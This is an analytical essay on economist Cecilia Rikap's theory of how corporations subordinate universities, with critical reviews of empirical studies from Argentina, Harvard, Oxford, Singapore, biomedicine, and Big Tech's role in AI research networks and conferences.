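# Cecilia Rikap on universities, corporate capital and Big Tech's hold on AI research

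## How universities come to serve corporate capital

Cecilia Rikap is an economist at University College London who studies how large companies gain control of knowledge. She argues that a few corporations profit from research that many other people and organisations carry out, and that most research universities now work for those corporations on unequal terms. Her argument builds on a Marxist theory of how some firms dominate others, which she extended to universities. She developed it from 2017 on, partly with Hugo Harari-Kermadec, a French economist with a doctorate in mathematics who writes about university rankings and tuition fees. Later she applied it to academic research on artificial intelligence and its reliance on Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

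### Monopoly over knowledge

Rikap uses *intellectual monopoly* to mean a firm whose profits depend on lasting private control of knowledge and data, much of it produced by others. This differs from a textbook monopolist, which is the only seller of a good. An intellectual monopoly patents the knowledge or keeps it secret and uses it freely, while everyone else pays for access or does without. The income it draws from that control is called *intellectual rent*. The broader term "intellectual monopoly capitalism" comes from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano.

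Rikap (2023), in *Capitalism as Usual?*, argues that some firms now earn lasting extra profit from innovation, whereas on the usual account that profit ends once competitors copy the new product or technique. She attributes this partly to law and partly to the nature of knowledge. The United States tightened and extended intellectual property rights from the 1980s, and a mid-1990s international agreement, TRIPS, extended the stricter rules to other countries. Unlike an oilfield, knowledge can be used by any number of people in any number of places at once, so its owner can shut out users everywhere.

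In *El capitalismo como sistema de poder* (2018), Rikap described how a firm's temporary lead might become lasting. A firm innovates, partly by luck, and spends some of the extra profit on further research. If it succeeds again before the rest of the industry has fully adopted the first innovation, its lead widens and its budget for a third attempt grows. After enough rounds, a few firms have an ongoing capacity to innovate and the others have lost control over their own techniques.

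This shows that a lead can become permanent, but not how often that happens. Rikap is arguing against Marxists such as Anwar Shaikh, who hold that competing ideas eventually erode every innovator's rent. Which of them is right about a given industry is an empirical question.

In Rikap's view, firms on the losing side have no better option than *subordination*, in which they let another firm plan their work and give up part of the gain. Her standard example is Foxconn, which assembles iPhones for Apple. A firm in Foxconn's position owns its factories, but Rikap describes its control over them as legal rather than real. The lead firm sets the prices, typically using close knowledge of the production process, and can also dictate quality standards and exclusivity. When Apple moved part of the premium iPhone business to Luxshare, a Chinese rival of Foxconn, it invested specifically in integrating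 Luxshare into its supply chain, and within a few months Luxshare was delivering last-minute orders. Subordinate firms often make up for what they lose by squeezing their workers' pay and conditions.

Assemblers' thin margins prove little by themselves, since competition among them would have the same effect. Rikap needs to show that Apple plans work inside firms it doesn't own, and the Luxshare episode is decent evidence that it does.

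### From three kinds of firm to three kinds of university

Rikap took the idea of planning from Pablo Levín, an economist at the University of Buenos Aires, whose 1997 book *El capital tecnológico* sorts firms by their relation to innovation. An *enhanced* enterprise plans innovation and, through it, the production of other firms. It decides what they make, how much and by what technique, and offers them a contract with fixed terms, which they can accept or refuse. A *technological* enterprise carries out at least one stage of an innovation but loses the gains to the enhanced enterprise that planned the whole innovation. A *simple* enterprise has lost the capacity to innovate and tries to adopt what others devise. Levín uses the term "innovation circuit" for all the organisations that together produce an innovation, from the basic discovery to the adaptations needed to use it in a factory.

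Di Matteo (1998), who interviewed Levín, reported in *El capitalismo provoca dolor y miseria para la mayoría de la humanidad* that Levín's own scheme had a fourth type of firm, which Rikap leaves out. This is the old-style firm still headed by its founder, a survivor of nineteenth-century capitalism. Two other details from the interview are relevant to universities. First, a firm's size doesn't determine its type. Levín counted South Korea's giant carmakers as simple enterprises, because firms of that kind do research only to adopt or adapt technology. Second, a technological enterprise, usually small and informal, makes something that only an enhanced enterprise can put to productive use. This partly explains why the inventor loses out, since a seller with very few possible customers has little say over the price.

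Rikap applied the scheme to universities in two 2017 papers. *The Differentiated Market-University* (Rikap, 2017) gives the shorter account, and *The Meanings of University's Autonomy in Western History* (Rikap, 2017) gives a longer one, with the history and examples. She starts from the fact that universities now sell courses to students, research to companies and licences on patents. This brings them into markets where some firms already dominate others, and each university ends up in one of the positions those markets offer.

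A university's position depends on whether it takes part in innovation circuits and, if it does, who keeps the profit. A university that doesn't take part, and lives mainly by selling teaching, resembles a simple enterprise. One that takes part but loses the profit to a corporation resembles a technological enterprise. One that keeps a significant share of the profit, and can dominate the circuit, resembles an enhanced enterprise. In 2017 Rikap named the three the single purpose, the technological and the enhanced university. By 2020 she was calling them teaching institutions, subordinate research universities and academic intellectual monopolies.

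She compares them in the longer 2017 paper and again in a summary of the later work that she wrote for Marxist Sociology:

| | Teaching institution | Subordinate research university | Academic intellectual monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets research priorities** | Researchers, where any research survives | Mostly the corporation that plans the innovation | Managers and governing boards, from the top down |
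| **Who keeps the profit from research** | Little or none arises | Mostly the corporation | Mostly the university |
| **Financial freedom** | Low: fees and shrinking public grants | Low: tight budgets, sponsors and competitive grants | High: sponsors, grants and an endowment |
| **Academic freedom** | Narrow in teaching, perhaps wider in research | Narrow, because of sponsors and lack of money | Narrow in spite of the money |

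Money and academic freedom have separate rows because Rikap distinguishes several kinds of autonomy, and a university can have one without another. Medieval universities were guilds that fought bishops and feudal lords for corporate autonomy, the right to make their own rules and judge their own members. Wilhelm von Humboldt's 1810 plan for the University of Berlin centred on autonomy of reason, the freedom to teach, learn and do research. Rikap also counts financial autonomy, because the other two were of little use without a sufficient budget.

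Rikap argues that an academic intellectual monopoly constrains its researchers despite having plenty of money, because senior managers who won't do the research themselves choose its direction to maintain the university's market position. A lecturer at a teaching institution who manages to find time for research may be freer, because corporations take less interest in the work, but mostly can't afford expensive science.

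Rikap words both claims cautiously and doesn't measure either. The claim about rich universities looks weaker. Her evidence is that company executives sit on these universities' boards, which gives the companies access and perhaps influence, but she doesn't show a board turning down research that the university's academics wanted to do.

Her example of a teaching institution is the University of Buenos Aires, where she worked at the time. In 2012, 37 per cent of the money the university raised for itself came from training agreements, 25.7 per cent from tuition and other fees, 14.6 per cent from hospital fees, and only 3.8 per cent from technology transfer. Firms took part in just 1.9 per cent of the articles its researchers published with other organisations between 2009 and 2012. Buenos Aires is Argentina's flagship university and does research, so the label "teaching institution" describes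 what a university sells more than the work its staff do.

Rikap's example of a subordinate research university is the National University of Singapore (NUS), and her example of an academic intellectual monopoly is Harvard. Public money turned NUS from a teaching institution into a research one, but companies that share its patents can use them for free and owe it none of the profit. Other companies see little point in licensing a patent that a competitor already uses for free.

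Each example fits its type well enough, but Rikap uses a different measure for each: income shares for Buenos Aires, patent terms for Singapore, and ownership rules and wealth for Harvard. This makes it hard to tell how to classify other universities or how many there are of each type. The typology also risks being circular. A university counts as an academic intellectual monopoly because it keeps the profits, so the label can't also explain why it keeps them. The explanation has to come from somewhere else, such as Harvard's long head start, which Rikap mentions.

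### What "direct" subordination means

Long before universities sold anything to firms, they served capitalism by training professionals and producing general knowledge that firms could use. In *The Direct Subordination of Universities to the Accumulation of Capital* (*Capital & Class*, 2020), the economists Rikap and Harari-Kermadec call this indirect participation. People thought of the university as contributing from outside the market. Rikap and Harari-Kermadec argue that universities have since become part of the structures through which firms accumulate capital by turning profit into more capital.

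"Direct" therefore doesn't require that a corporation own the university or give orders to its deans. In the longer 2017 paper, Rikap cites the University of Wisconsin and others that followed its lead, which once helped all the producers of a given commodity improve their techniques, benefiting the whole industry. When a subordinate research university joins an innovation circuit today, the gain goes to the corporation that planned the circuit.

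In the summary for Marxist Sociology, Rikap describes subordination in terms of both knowledge and money. A subordinate university has little or no say over research priorities in the networks it joins, and limited chances of earning anything from what it finds. One of her cases is the Oxford Covid-19 vaccine, which university scholars researched mainly with public funds. Oxford then signed an exclusive deal with AstraZeneca without a guarantee of low prices. This case is hard to fit into the typology, because Oxford's wealth and high rankings should make it an academic intellectual monopoly, yet a corporation got the product.

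Rikap and Harari-Kermadec distinguish two sides of the change: how the university behaves like a firm, selling its teaching and research on terms that depend on its bargaining power, and what happens to academic work.

### Academic work as commodity production

Marx held that goods can trade against each other only because they have something in common, the labour in them, taken simply as a quantity. He called this abstract labour, as opposed to the concrete work of baking or weaving. Harari-Kermadec thinks measurement is making academic work abstract in the same way.

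Harari-Kermadec gave his best example in an interview with the French review Contretemps, *L'Université marchandisée. Entretien avec Hugo Harari-Kermadec*. In 2019, a year after recruiting a Nobel laureate, the Université Paris-Sud overtook Sorbonne Université to become the top French university in the Shanghai ranking, a yearly league table of the world's universities. So a single appointment changed the rank of an institution with thousands of staff and tens of thousands of students. He is sure that the university's leaders made the appointment to climb the table, not to strengthen an existing laboratory.

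In England or the United States, he continues, a higher rank lets a university raise its fees. Its managers can then estimate the return on hiring a laureate and compare it with the return on an advertising campaign or a renovated sports facility. The laureate will do research either way, but the reason for the appointment has changed. French universities can't use a ranking to raise fees, but the state still makes them compete for grants of several hundred million euros, and applicants must show that they will rank very high.

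Harari-Kermadec doesn't think the change depends on privatisation. A public university can behave like a business, or private partners can collect the surplus that academics produce. He says the second is especially true of research, and here his argument overlaps with Rikap's. Boulet and Harari-Kermadec's *Quantification in the Higher Education Marketisation Process* (2014), an earlier case study of an English university, describes the state and the university's management as using figures to turn teaching and research into interchangeable items, each reducible to one criterion or a very few.

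In *Classement de Shanghai et marchandisation de l'université*, the conclusion of his book on the subject, Harari-Kermadec (2019) rejects any single overall score and proposes many partial indicators that people can argue over together. One would track how unequally a country divides money among its universities, modelled on the Gini index of income inequality.

Descamps (2021), in *Hugo Harari-Kermadec*, a generally favourable review of the book, complains that the facts are sometimes too few to show that the phenomena are general. That seems fair, since the Paris-Sud appointment is a vivid example of a ranking steering a decision, but only one example. The theory also has a gap, because a common measure makes things comparable without necessarily putting them up for sale. Schools, for instance, grade pupils without putting them on a market. Harari-Kermadec more or less grants this when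 he says that France has no commercial sale of courses and degrees yet, and that the measuring prepares the ground for one, which makes the last step of his argument a forecast.

In the summary for Marxist Sociology, Rikap says the pressure is worst at subordinate research universities, which try to satisfy both their own government's evaluations and the global rankings in the hope of joining the elite. Staff there work longer hours and narrow their questions to publish faster. Teaching institutions focus instead on graduation and student satisfaction, and some set a maximum failure rate. Academic intellectual monopolies do well on the metrics anyway and so attract most of the money. They also pay staff better, though mainly those with tenure.

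Insecure contracts are common to all three types, but their link to corporations is the weakest. Harari-Kermadec describes French lecturers who teach permanent courses at an hourly rate and wait a year for their pay, but he told Contretemps that the main cause is austerity in public budgets. A government can cut budgets without any corporation planning the university's research. Poor universities may plausibly make easier partners for rich companies, but then insecurity would be a cause of subordination rather than a result of it.

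### Does private money make a university freer?

Some scholars conclude nearly the opposite about private income. They argue that a university funded only by the state has to do what the state wants, whereas one that also gets money from companies, donors and fee-paying students can risk displeasing any one of them. Rikap cites Burton Clark, who wrote about entrepreneurial universities, as one of those who think such diversification increases autonomy. She contrasts this view with that of several authors who say that privately funded academics tend to take up their sponsors' questions, and that subjects with commercial promise come first.

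Rikap argues that diversifying funders helps only universities with bargaining power. An academic intellectual monopoly can attract competing corporate funders and set its own conditions. A subordinate research university accepts the company's terms, so adding more corporate funders doesn't make it freer. Even an academic intellectual monopoly gains only financial autonomy, which Rikap insists doesn't guarantee academic freedom.

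The point about bargaining is a good one, and counting sources of income does miss it. The point about academic freedom is harder to accept as it stands, because Rikap's own examples count against it. She notes that elite American universities use their wealth to support the humanities, which bring in little. She also recalls that Humboldt wanted the king to grant the University of Berlin land, so that it would have an income the state couldn't use against it, though the university never got the land. Both cases suggest that money without conditions does make universities freer, whether it comes from a donor or a king. If so, the two camps are partly talking about different kinds of money, since an endowment comes with few conditions and a research contract with many.

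State funding isn't neutral either. Rikap's history includes many governments that tried to run the universities they paid for, and the French state made the Shanghai ranking matter as much as it does in France. A fair test would compare corporate contracts with public funding as governments actually give it. It could look at researchers in the same field, at universities with different mixes of income, and find out who chose their topics. Rikap's 2017 papers make no such comparison, so her claim that private funding deprives most universities of their autonomy remains a theoretical argument.

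### Beyond "academic capitalism"

The idea of academic capitalism was already twenty years old in 2017. Sheila Slaughter and Larry Leslie had used the term in 1997 to describe how, as public subsidies shrink, universities and their staff compete for contracts, donations, partnerships and fees, and start to behave like market actors. Rikap accepts this description but objects that the literature treats commercialisation as one general trend, which may meet different local conditions but doesn't itself sort universities into kinds. While other scholars, such as Simon Marginson, had studied the hierarchy of status and prestige among universities, Rikap ranks universities by their position in relation to corporations.

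On Rikap's theory, one university may be growing rich while another that patents just as much subsidises a corporation. The older measure would count both as equally capitalist, so telling them apart requires checking who owns the results and who earns from them. The theory also implies that a subordinate research university could be badly advised to become more entrepreneurial, since more joint projects on the same terms would give more away.

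The weak spot is the comparison with firms. A firm exists to make a profit, so it fails if it loses the profit from its inventions, but a university has several purposes, some vague and some conflicting. A public university whose discovery ends up in a company's product may have done just what taxpayers wanted. Whether it has lost anything depends on what the public pays for the product and on whether other firms and researchers can still use the discovery. Rikap says that commerce won't take over every activity in every university, and she points to the community work that the University of Buenos Aires still does. She ends the longer 2017 paper by calling the typology preliminary and in need of wide empirical testing.

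## What the studies of universities and researchers found

### Young researchers in Argentina

Between 2005 and 2015, Argentina's government tried to bring academic research closer to industry. Academics in Latin America had long tended to reject links with companies as a threat to their autonomy. When the policies began, doctoral and postdoctoral fellows in Argentina didn't see such links as a relevant part of their job. In *Motivations for collaborating with industry*, Rikap and Harari-Kermadec (2021) surveyed a later group of fellows to find out whether the government had changed this view.

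It had tried in three main ways. A national science plan named six strategic research areas (agro-industry, environment, social development, energy, industry and health), which received their own grants and research posts. From 2012, the national research council, CONICET, gave researchers credit for technology transfer in its evaluations. The most direct policy was competitive grants from the national science agency, some of which required a company or other organisation to share the cost. The agency ran one call jointly with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Between 2009 and 2015, the number of projects the agency funded rose from 1,710 to 2,724, and its funding grew by 140 per cent after inflation.

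Nobody had a complete list of the country's 13,661 fellows, so Rikap and Harari-Kermadec couldn't draw a random sample. In September 2016 they posted a questionnaire in the fellows' online groups, the largest of which had over 13,000 members, and asked people to forward it. After a month they had 603 usable answers, or 4.4 per cent of all fellows. They then weighted the answers to match the mix of fields and provinces among CONICET's fellows, who make up 80 per cent of the total.

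Their measure of collaboration with industry came from four questions:

- whether the fellow's institute had private sponsors
- whether the institute or the fellow adapted research to private sponsorship
- whether academia is always looking for links with the private sector
- whether the fellow regularly delivered results to an outside party that had asked for the research

The answers were strongly correlated. Rikap and Harari-Kermadec combined them by principal component analysis, which replaces several related measures with one score that keeps most of their information. They then used a linear regression to estimate how the score varied with each factor when the others stayed fixed. The table shows their simplest and fullest models.

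| Factor | Simplest model | Fullest model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts research to the ministry's strategic areas | 0.113*** | 0.109*** |
| Science agency grants | 0.068 | −0.024 |
| Adapts research to tight budgets | 0.207*** | 0.153** |
| Adapts research to evaluation criteria | | 0.036 |
| Teamwork | | 0.050** |
| Works at a national university | −0.196*** | −0.210*** |
| Exact and natural sciences | | −0.350*** |
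| Social sciences and humanities | | −0.608*** |
| Life and health sciences | | −0.281** |
| Technology | | 0.332 |
| Age | | −0.011 |
| Female | | −0.115* |

*Fields are relative to agricultural sciences and engineering. \*\*\* p < 0.001, \*\* p < 0.01, \* p < 0.05. The score has no natural unit.*

The grants meant to foster collaboration were not significantly associated with it, but working in the strategic areas was. Rikap and Harari-Kermadec conclude that the direct policy failed and the indirect one worked. They suggest that the new evaluation criteria made no difference because appointments and promotions still depended mainly on published papers.

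The result on grants is weaker than it looks because the variable covered all the agency's grants, though only some required a partner. Any effect of those schemes could have been lost among the rest. The result on strategic areas may have arisen because the ministry chose areas that suited industry, so the topics of fellows whose laboratories already worked with companies qualified. A single survey, taken after the policies had ended, can't show which came first.

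The score is also hard to interpret, because it mixes attitudes with conduct. A fellow would answer yes to the third question whether they approve of academia's search for corporate partners or deplore it. The first question is about the institute, so a fellow could score higher because of a sponsor they had never dealt with. The score probably measures exposure to industry better than willingness to work with it.

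Some of the explanatory factors are also self-reported, so a fellow who generally feels pressured might report adapting to everything. That can't be the whole explanation, because adapting to evaluation criteria had no association with the score.

Because the fellows chose whether to answer, the survey can't show what share of Argentina's young researchers work with companies. Weighting corrects for field and province, but not for how strongly people feel about corporate sponsorship. The associations may still hold more widely if the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. But a forwarded questionnaire tends to reach colleagues in the same laboratory, whose answers are likely to be similar, so the results may seem more statistically significant than they are. Hülskamp, Canals and Ortoll Espinet (2025), in *Understanding academia-industry collaboration in a developing economic environment*,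 surveyed researchers in Bariloche, Argentina, and also found that a researcher's employer and discipline mattered, but their sample had the same weakness.

The most useful result for Rikap's theory is probably that fellows who adapted their research to a lack of money scored higher, which fits her view that poverty pushes academics towards corporate sponsors. Fellows at national universities scored lower than those at CONICET institutes and elsewhere. Rikap and Harari-Kermadec think a tradition of autonomy may explain this, perhaps along with bureaucracy. These universities therefore seem to have partly resisted the trend. None of the four questions covered who chose the research topic or who profited from the results, the two things that define subordination.

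### Harvard's money and Oxford's vaccine

In her summary for Marxist Sociology, Rikap says Harvard is financially autonomous and keeps the profits from its research, whoever sponsors it. She also says a board of trustees with members from Google and Snap sets the university's research priorities.

Harvard Management Company's *FY25 HMC Annual Report* (2025) put Harvard's endowment at $56.9 billion in June 2025. Blonigen and Lee's *Harvard Endowment Soars to $68 Billion After 27 Percent Return* (2026) put it at nearly $68 billion a year later. It now supplies nearly 40 per cent of the university's operating revenue. However, an endowment consists of gifts and the returns on investing them, and Rikap's summary gives no figure for what Harvard earns from its discoveries. Harvard is also not unusual in owning the results of its research, since American law has let universities own inventions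 made with federal money since 1980.

The claim of financial autonomy needs qualifying. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), Harvard spent $1.2 billion on research that year, down from $1.4 billion. The federal government supplied $506 million, the university itself about $400 million, and all other sponsors, including companies, $333 million, or just over a quarter. The recent pressure on Harvard's research has come from the federal government, and the endowment didn't fully make up for the lost money.

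Over 80 per cent of Harvard's endowment is restricted to particular purposes, according to Harvard University's *fy25 financial overview*. Endowment income therefore often comes with conditions, although a donor who paid for a professorship decades ago has less say over this year's experiments than a company with a research contract.

Harvard also has two governing boards rather than one board of trustees. The Harvard Crimson's *Pritzker Says She is Open to Meeting with White House Officials* (2026) describes them as the Corporation and the lower-ranking Board of Overseers, whose members are elected alumni. Rikap doesn't say which board the Google and Snap members she mentions sat on. This matters because a technology executive whom alumni elected to the Board of Overseers is weaker evidence of corporate control than one on the Corporation.

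Rikap complains about the price of Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine but leaves out part of the deal with AstraZeneca. When the two announced it in April 2020, they said they would operate on a not-for-profit basis for the duration of the pandemic and that Oxford would take no royalties in that time. The commitment was temporary and didn't fix a price, and AstraZeneca began signing contracts for a modest profit in late 2021, so Rikap's worry about the longer term was reasonable. But Oxford had given up income it could have tried to bargain for, and a typology based on who keeps the profit has no obvious place for a university that chooses not to take it.

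### Singapore's patents

Singapore's government wanted to build world-class universities that would earn intellectual rents and help local firms catch up with foreign ones. Rikap and Flacher (2020), in *Who collects intellectual rents from knowledge and innovation hubs?*, found that the universities did catch up in research, but that foreign companies, particularly multinationals, captured most of the rents at the expense of local companies and research institutions.

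Rikap also drew on interviews about the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University. A passage from her book in C4SIF's *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* describes both universities as patenting more and founding start-ups but collecting barely any rent. Her interviewees agreed that companies in some industries can easily get around a patent, and that suing them is expensive and can take years. Companies therefore have less reason to pay for a licence.

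Any small patent owner would face those obstacles, whether or not a large corporation had planned the research. Corporate partners' free use of shared patents is better evidence of unequal bargaining.

Universities normally seem to earn little from patents. UNSW BusinessThink's *Should universities try to capture more value from their research?* cites a survey in which American universities reported about $9.56 billion in licensing revenue between 1991 and 2010. That averages roughly $480 million a year for all of them together, less than half of what Harvard alone now spends on research in a year. Low licence income on its own therefore can't distinguish a subordinate research university from the rest. To do that, one would need to know what the companies earned from the same inventions.

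### Who shapes biomedical research?

Surveys and interviews have another weakness, because researchers may not notice what influences them. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues, including Rikap, tried to avoid this problem in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* (2021) by looking at what biomedical researchers publish and with whom. They analysed 95,415 papers published from 1999 to 2018 in the field's 30 journals with the highest impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles.

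Testoni and colleagues first mapped the 200 institutions that published the most. They compared the number of papers each pair wrote together with the number expected by chance, given how often each institution appeared in co-authorships. For instance, if two institutions accounted for 1,000 and 500 of 50,000 appearances, they would be expected to write 1,000 × 500 / 50,000, or 10, joint papers by chance. They then linked the pairs with the strongest ties and used an algorithm to find clusters of institutions that mostly worked with each other.

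The maps for 1999–2008 and 2009–2018 each included five drug companies, with Pfizer and Amgen replacing Merck and AstraZeneca on the second. The companies' links to other institutions rose from 15 to 32. Roche went from a single link inside its own cluster to links with 11 institutions in four clusters. Testoni and colleagues think that a company's priorities can spread through such links between clusters to researchers who have never worked with it.

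Testoni and colleagues then sorted the most common phrases in titles, keywords and abstracts by topic. About 40 per cent concerned molecular and cell biology, nearly 15 per cent cancer and 8 per cent heart disease. Pathogens and environmental causes of disease each accounted for about 1 per cent or less. They conclude that drug companies help set an agenda that favours new drugs over prevention and neglects infectious disease.

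The maps show that companies were part of the network but still minor members of it. On a measure of how often an institution lies on the shortest path between two others, Roche scored 0.003 in the second period, compared with 0.062 for the University of London. The rise in company links is also hard to interpret, because links between clusters increased across the whole network. The share of papers with an author from the top 200 institutions fell from 91 to 81 per cent, which does not fit well with the team's view that research increasingly revolves around a leading group.

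Inferring influence from joint papers is the weakest step in the argument. A joint paper doesn't show whose idea it was, and Testoni and colleagues say that priorities can pass across a bridge in both directions. They didn't look at who funded the papers or compare the companies' own research topics with those of the field.

There are other possible reasons for the focus on cancer. Six of the 30 journals specialise in it, and governments in rich countries have their own reasons to fund research on a disease that kills so many of their citizens. The count for molecular biology includes laboratory techniques that researchers also use to study viruses, so it doesn't show that they were ignoring infections. The very low count for pathogens is more persuasive, but it shows only that there was a gap in the research, not that companies caused it.

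### What would count against the theory

So far these studies mostly illustrate Rikap's theory rather than test it. The Argentine survey tested government policy. The Singapore case comes closest to testing her own claims, since the universities there could have turned out to earn a good deal from their patents. If they had, she could still have reclassified them as academic intellectual monopolies.

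A proper test would first sort universities by a measure that doesn't depend on who keeps the profit, such as their wealth or the number of companies competing to fund them. It would then compare the contracts they signed with the same company for similar research. If poorer universities got about the same share of the profit as Harvard, and as much say over the research topics, Rikap would be wrong about bargaining power.

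Her claim about research agendas is harder to test. If universities with no company co-authors had turned to cancer just as quickly as those with many, that would seem to count against corporate influence. But Testoni and colleagues could reply that the companies' priorities had reached those universities indirectly, through shared partners. It would be more informative to know whether academics or companies took up a topic first. If academics usually did, the companies would look more like followers of academic research than its planners.

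## Joint papers, joint appointments and conferences in AI research

Academic AI research offers more to examine than biomedicine does, because technology companies write papers with academics, employ some of them part-time and help run the field's conferences. Rikap treats these links as parts of a *corporate innovation system*, the network of universities, start-ups and other firms whose research a leading company organises and draws on.

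The economist Ove Granstrand introduced the term "corporate innovation system" in 2000 for everyone and everything that matters to the innovations of a company or group of companies. In *Big tech, knowledge predation and the implications for development*, Rikap and Lundvall (2022) describe a system in which one dominant firm sets the general direction and captures most of the knowledge the others help to create. They build the system up from Levín's innovation circuits, each of which covers one innovation and then breaks up. The partners a company keeps returning to in one technology form an innovation network, and the system consists of all the company's networks and its own laboratories.

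This definition includes capture, so a long list of partners isn't enough to show that a company has such a system. Rikap and Lundvall looked for evidence of capture in patents.

### Many joint papers, few joint patents

They counted the papers that Amazon, Microsoft and Google published up to 2019 and the companies' patents and patent applications up to 2017, in all fields rather than only AI.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
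|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 824 | 17,405 | 6,447 |
| **Papers with outside co-authors** | 719 (87.3%) | 13,622 (78.3%) | 5,305 (82.3%) |
| **Outside organisations involved** | over 750 | over 4,000 | almost 2,400 |
| **Patents and applications** | 10,063 | 76,109 | 25,538 |
| **Share co-owned** | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **Number co-owned with universities** | 0 | 11 | 3 |

Amazon wrote 719 of its 824 papers with outsiders, or 87.3 per cent. It shared 13 of its 10,063 patents, or 0.13 per cent, all with other companies. The first share is about 675 times the second. Rikap and Lundvall give the ratio as 87,257, apparently because they rounded the patent share to 0.1 per cent and then expressed the ratio as a percentage. They conclude that the companies take knowledge from their partners, and they call this predation.

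Amazon could never have scored 1, though, because it had twelve times as many patents as papers. Even if every joint paper had led to a joint patent, it would have shared only 7 per cent of its patents and scored 12. Most of its patents presumably came from work that involved no academics. It is fairer to compare the number of joint papers, 719, with the number of patents shared with universities, which was zero, and that gap is still striking.

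Even so, it may have explanations other than predation. Anyone who contributes enough to a paper expects to be an author, whereas patent ownership depends on contracts, which the parties often sign before the work starts. Much AI research consists of mathematical methods that are hard to patent, and once a method is public, nobody else can normally patent it. A university may also patent its own part of the work and license it, and that patent won't appear among the company's.

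Co-ownership is also an odd measure for Rikap to choose. In the Singapore case she took shared patents as a sign of subordination, because the corporate partners could use them for free, but here she takes the lack of shared patents as a sign of much the same thing. Both arrangements may be bad for a university, but then the number of shared patents doesn't show how well it bargained. Harvard was one of Google's ten most frequent co-authors between 2014 and 2019, yet Stanford was the only university that shared patents with Google. Either Harvard is weaker against Google than Rikap's typology implies, or co-ownership doesn't measure bargaining power.

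Amazon's ten most frequent co-authors included Microsoft, Google and IBM. Rikap and Lundvall explain that the companies' systems overlap where they cooperate on expensive research. But nobody would call Microsoft subordinate to Amazon, so frequent co-authorship alone doesn't indicate subordination.

A more direct test would be to check whether the company alone had patented the ideas in the joint papers. Rikap and Lundvall didn't do this, but they cite the journalist Gabriel Popkin's interviews with academics the companies had funded. The companies avoided discussing new products with these academics and usually didn't share the profits from products based on their research.

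Rikap and Lundvall also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on patents. Anyone may use a published method, but the companies have the data and computers to make the most of it. This seems right, though it describes unequal resources more than predation. A larger share of the patents wouldn't help a university that can't afford to run the method.

In a 2026 interview with Green European Journal, *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants*, Rikap said the three companies co-produce around 90 per cent of their research with other organisations. The earlier counts, which gave 78 to 87 per cent, covered only published papers. They left out research that a company keeps to itself, so the true share is probably lower.

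### Professors with two employers

A company can also draw on a university through a researcher with a *double affiliation*, who holds posts at both at the same time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google from 2013 to 2023.

Rikap studied joint appointments using presentations at 14 leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2020. She gives the results in *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a report for the British think tank Common Wealth. Around 100 universities and public research institutes had scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. Most were in the United States, with others in Europe, China, Canada, Hong Kong and Israel. Google and Microsoft had more joint appointments than Amazon and Meta.

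A scholar with a joint appointment gets a very large salary while keeping the prestige of a university post and the students who come with it. The company gets part of a senior scientist's time and a link to those students and their ideas. Rikap describes AI scientists who work for Big Tech as a bridge between producing knowledge jointly and appropriating it. She says less about what the university gains, which is presumably a famous scientist on its staff who does some teaching.

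That may be quite valuable if the alternative is losing the professor. The report cites Gofman and Jin, who found that companies were hiring AI professors away from American and Canadian universities at an exponentially growing rate. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hired the most. Companies also compete for the people who might have replaced those professors. *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ranked Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, in that order, as the top recruiters of recent PhDs from leading American AI programmes.

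Rikap's figure of 100 counts institutions rather than people, so a university with one such professor counts the same as one with thirty. It may also include weaker ties, since a doctoral student who spends a summer at Microsoft might list both affiliations on a paper. The figure shows that the practice was widespread by 2020, but not how it affected research. Comparing professors' topics before and after they took a company post could show this, but Rikap doesn't do so.

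Still, double affiliation probably gives a company more control over academic research than joint papers or conferences do. A professor with a company contract has a manager there who can ask for particular work, whereas a co-author at another university can decline such a request.

### Who is central at the conferences

In AI, conferences have much of the role that journals have in other fields. They select papers by peer review, and publishing at a leading conference can establish a researcher's career. Rikap used her conference data to map which organisations' researchers had written papers together.

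An organisation has a central position in a research network if it lies on many of the shortest routes between other organisations. Suppose a university in Chile has never worked with Google but often writes papers with Stanford, which does work with Google. Google is two steps from the Chilean university and may lie on the shortest route from there to a laboratory in Zurich. In the network for 2018 to 2020, the last years in Rikap's data, Google and Microsoft were the most important intermediaries. Amazon, Meta and several Chinese companies were less central, but had become more central over time.

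Rikap concludes that Google and Microsoft were able to influence organisations that had never worked with them. They may have been, but the objection to the biomedical maps applies here too, because ideas can travel along a connection in either direction. An organisation that presents more papers will also tend to have more partners and lie on more of the routes between other organisations, whether or not it influences them. Comparing Google with a university that presented about as many papers would help to separate influence from size.

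Companies also help run the conferences. Rikap's most extreme case is NeurIPS, the main annual conference on machine learning, where Google had the most accepted papers in 2022. Google held nine of the 39 seats on the organising committee, or 23 per cent, and every other Big Tech company had at least one. Rikap says that committee members decide which papers are accepted or win prizes.

This overstates the power of Google's staff on the organising committee. Some committee members look after workshops, tutorials and other practical matters. Thousands of reviewers, who don't see the authors' names, do most of the judging of papers. Nine seats gave Google's staff a real say in how the conference ran, but not a veto over other people's papers.

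Companies were going to such meetings long before the current AI boom. Baruffaldi and Poege (2020), in *A Firm Scientific Community*, found more than 5,000 firms among the sponsors and authors at computer science conferences since 1996, mostly at the highly ranked ones. Rikap thinks Big Tech attends to recruit scientists and to shape what others regard as the frontier. Baruffaldi and Poege were interested in a third reason, that firms learn from the scientists there. If a company attends to learn, it is following the field at least as much as leading it.

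### Four company strategies

The companies don't all use these channels in the same way. Rikap (2024), in *Varieties of corporate innovation systems*, gives each one's approach to AI a label:

- **Microsoft: "frenemy".** Many Chinese organisations, and even direct competitors, belong to its system.
- **Google: "university".** It concentrates on fundamental AI and is central to the research field, but hadn't turned this into a clear business advantage.
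- **Amazon: "secrecy".** It takes in as much knowledge as it can and lets out as little as it can.
- **Facebook (now Meta): "application-centred".** It has the narrowest system of the four.

A working paper that preceded the article in 2023 rated the companies on each channel:

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conference presentations** | High | High | Low | Low |
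| **Part in conference committees** | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
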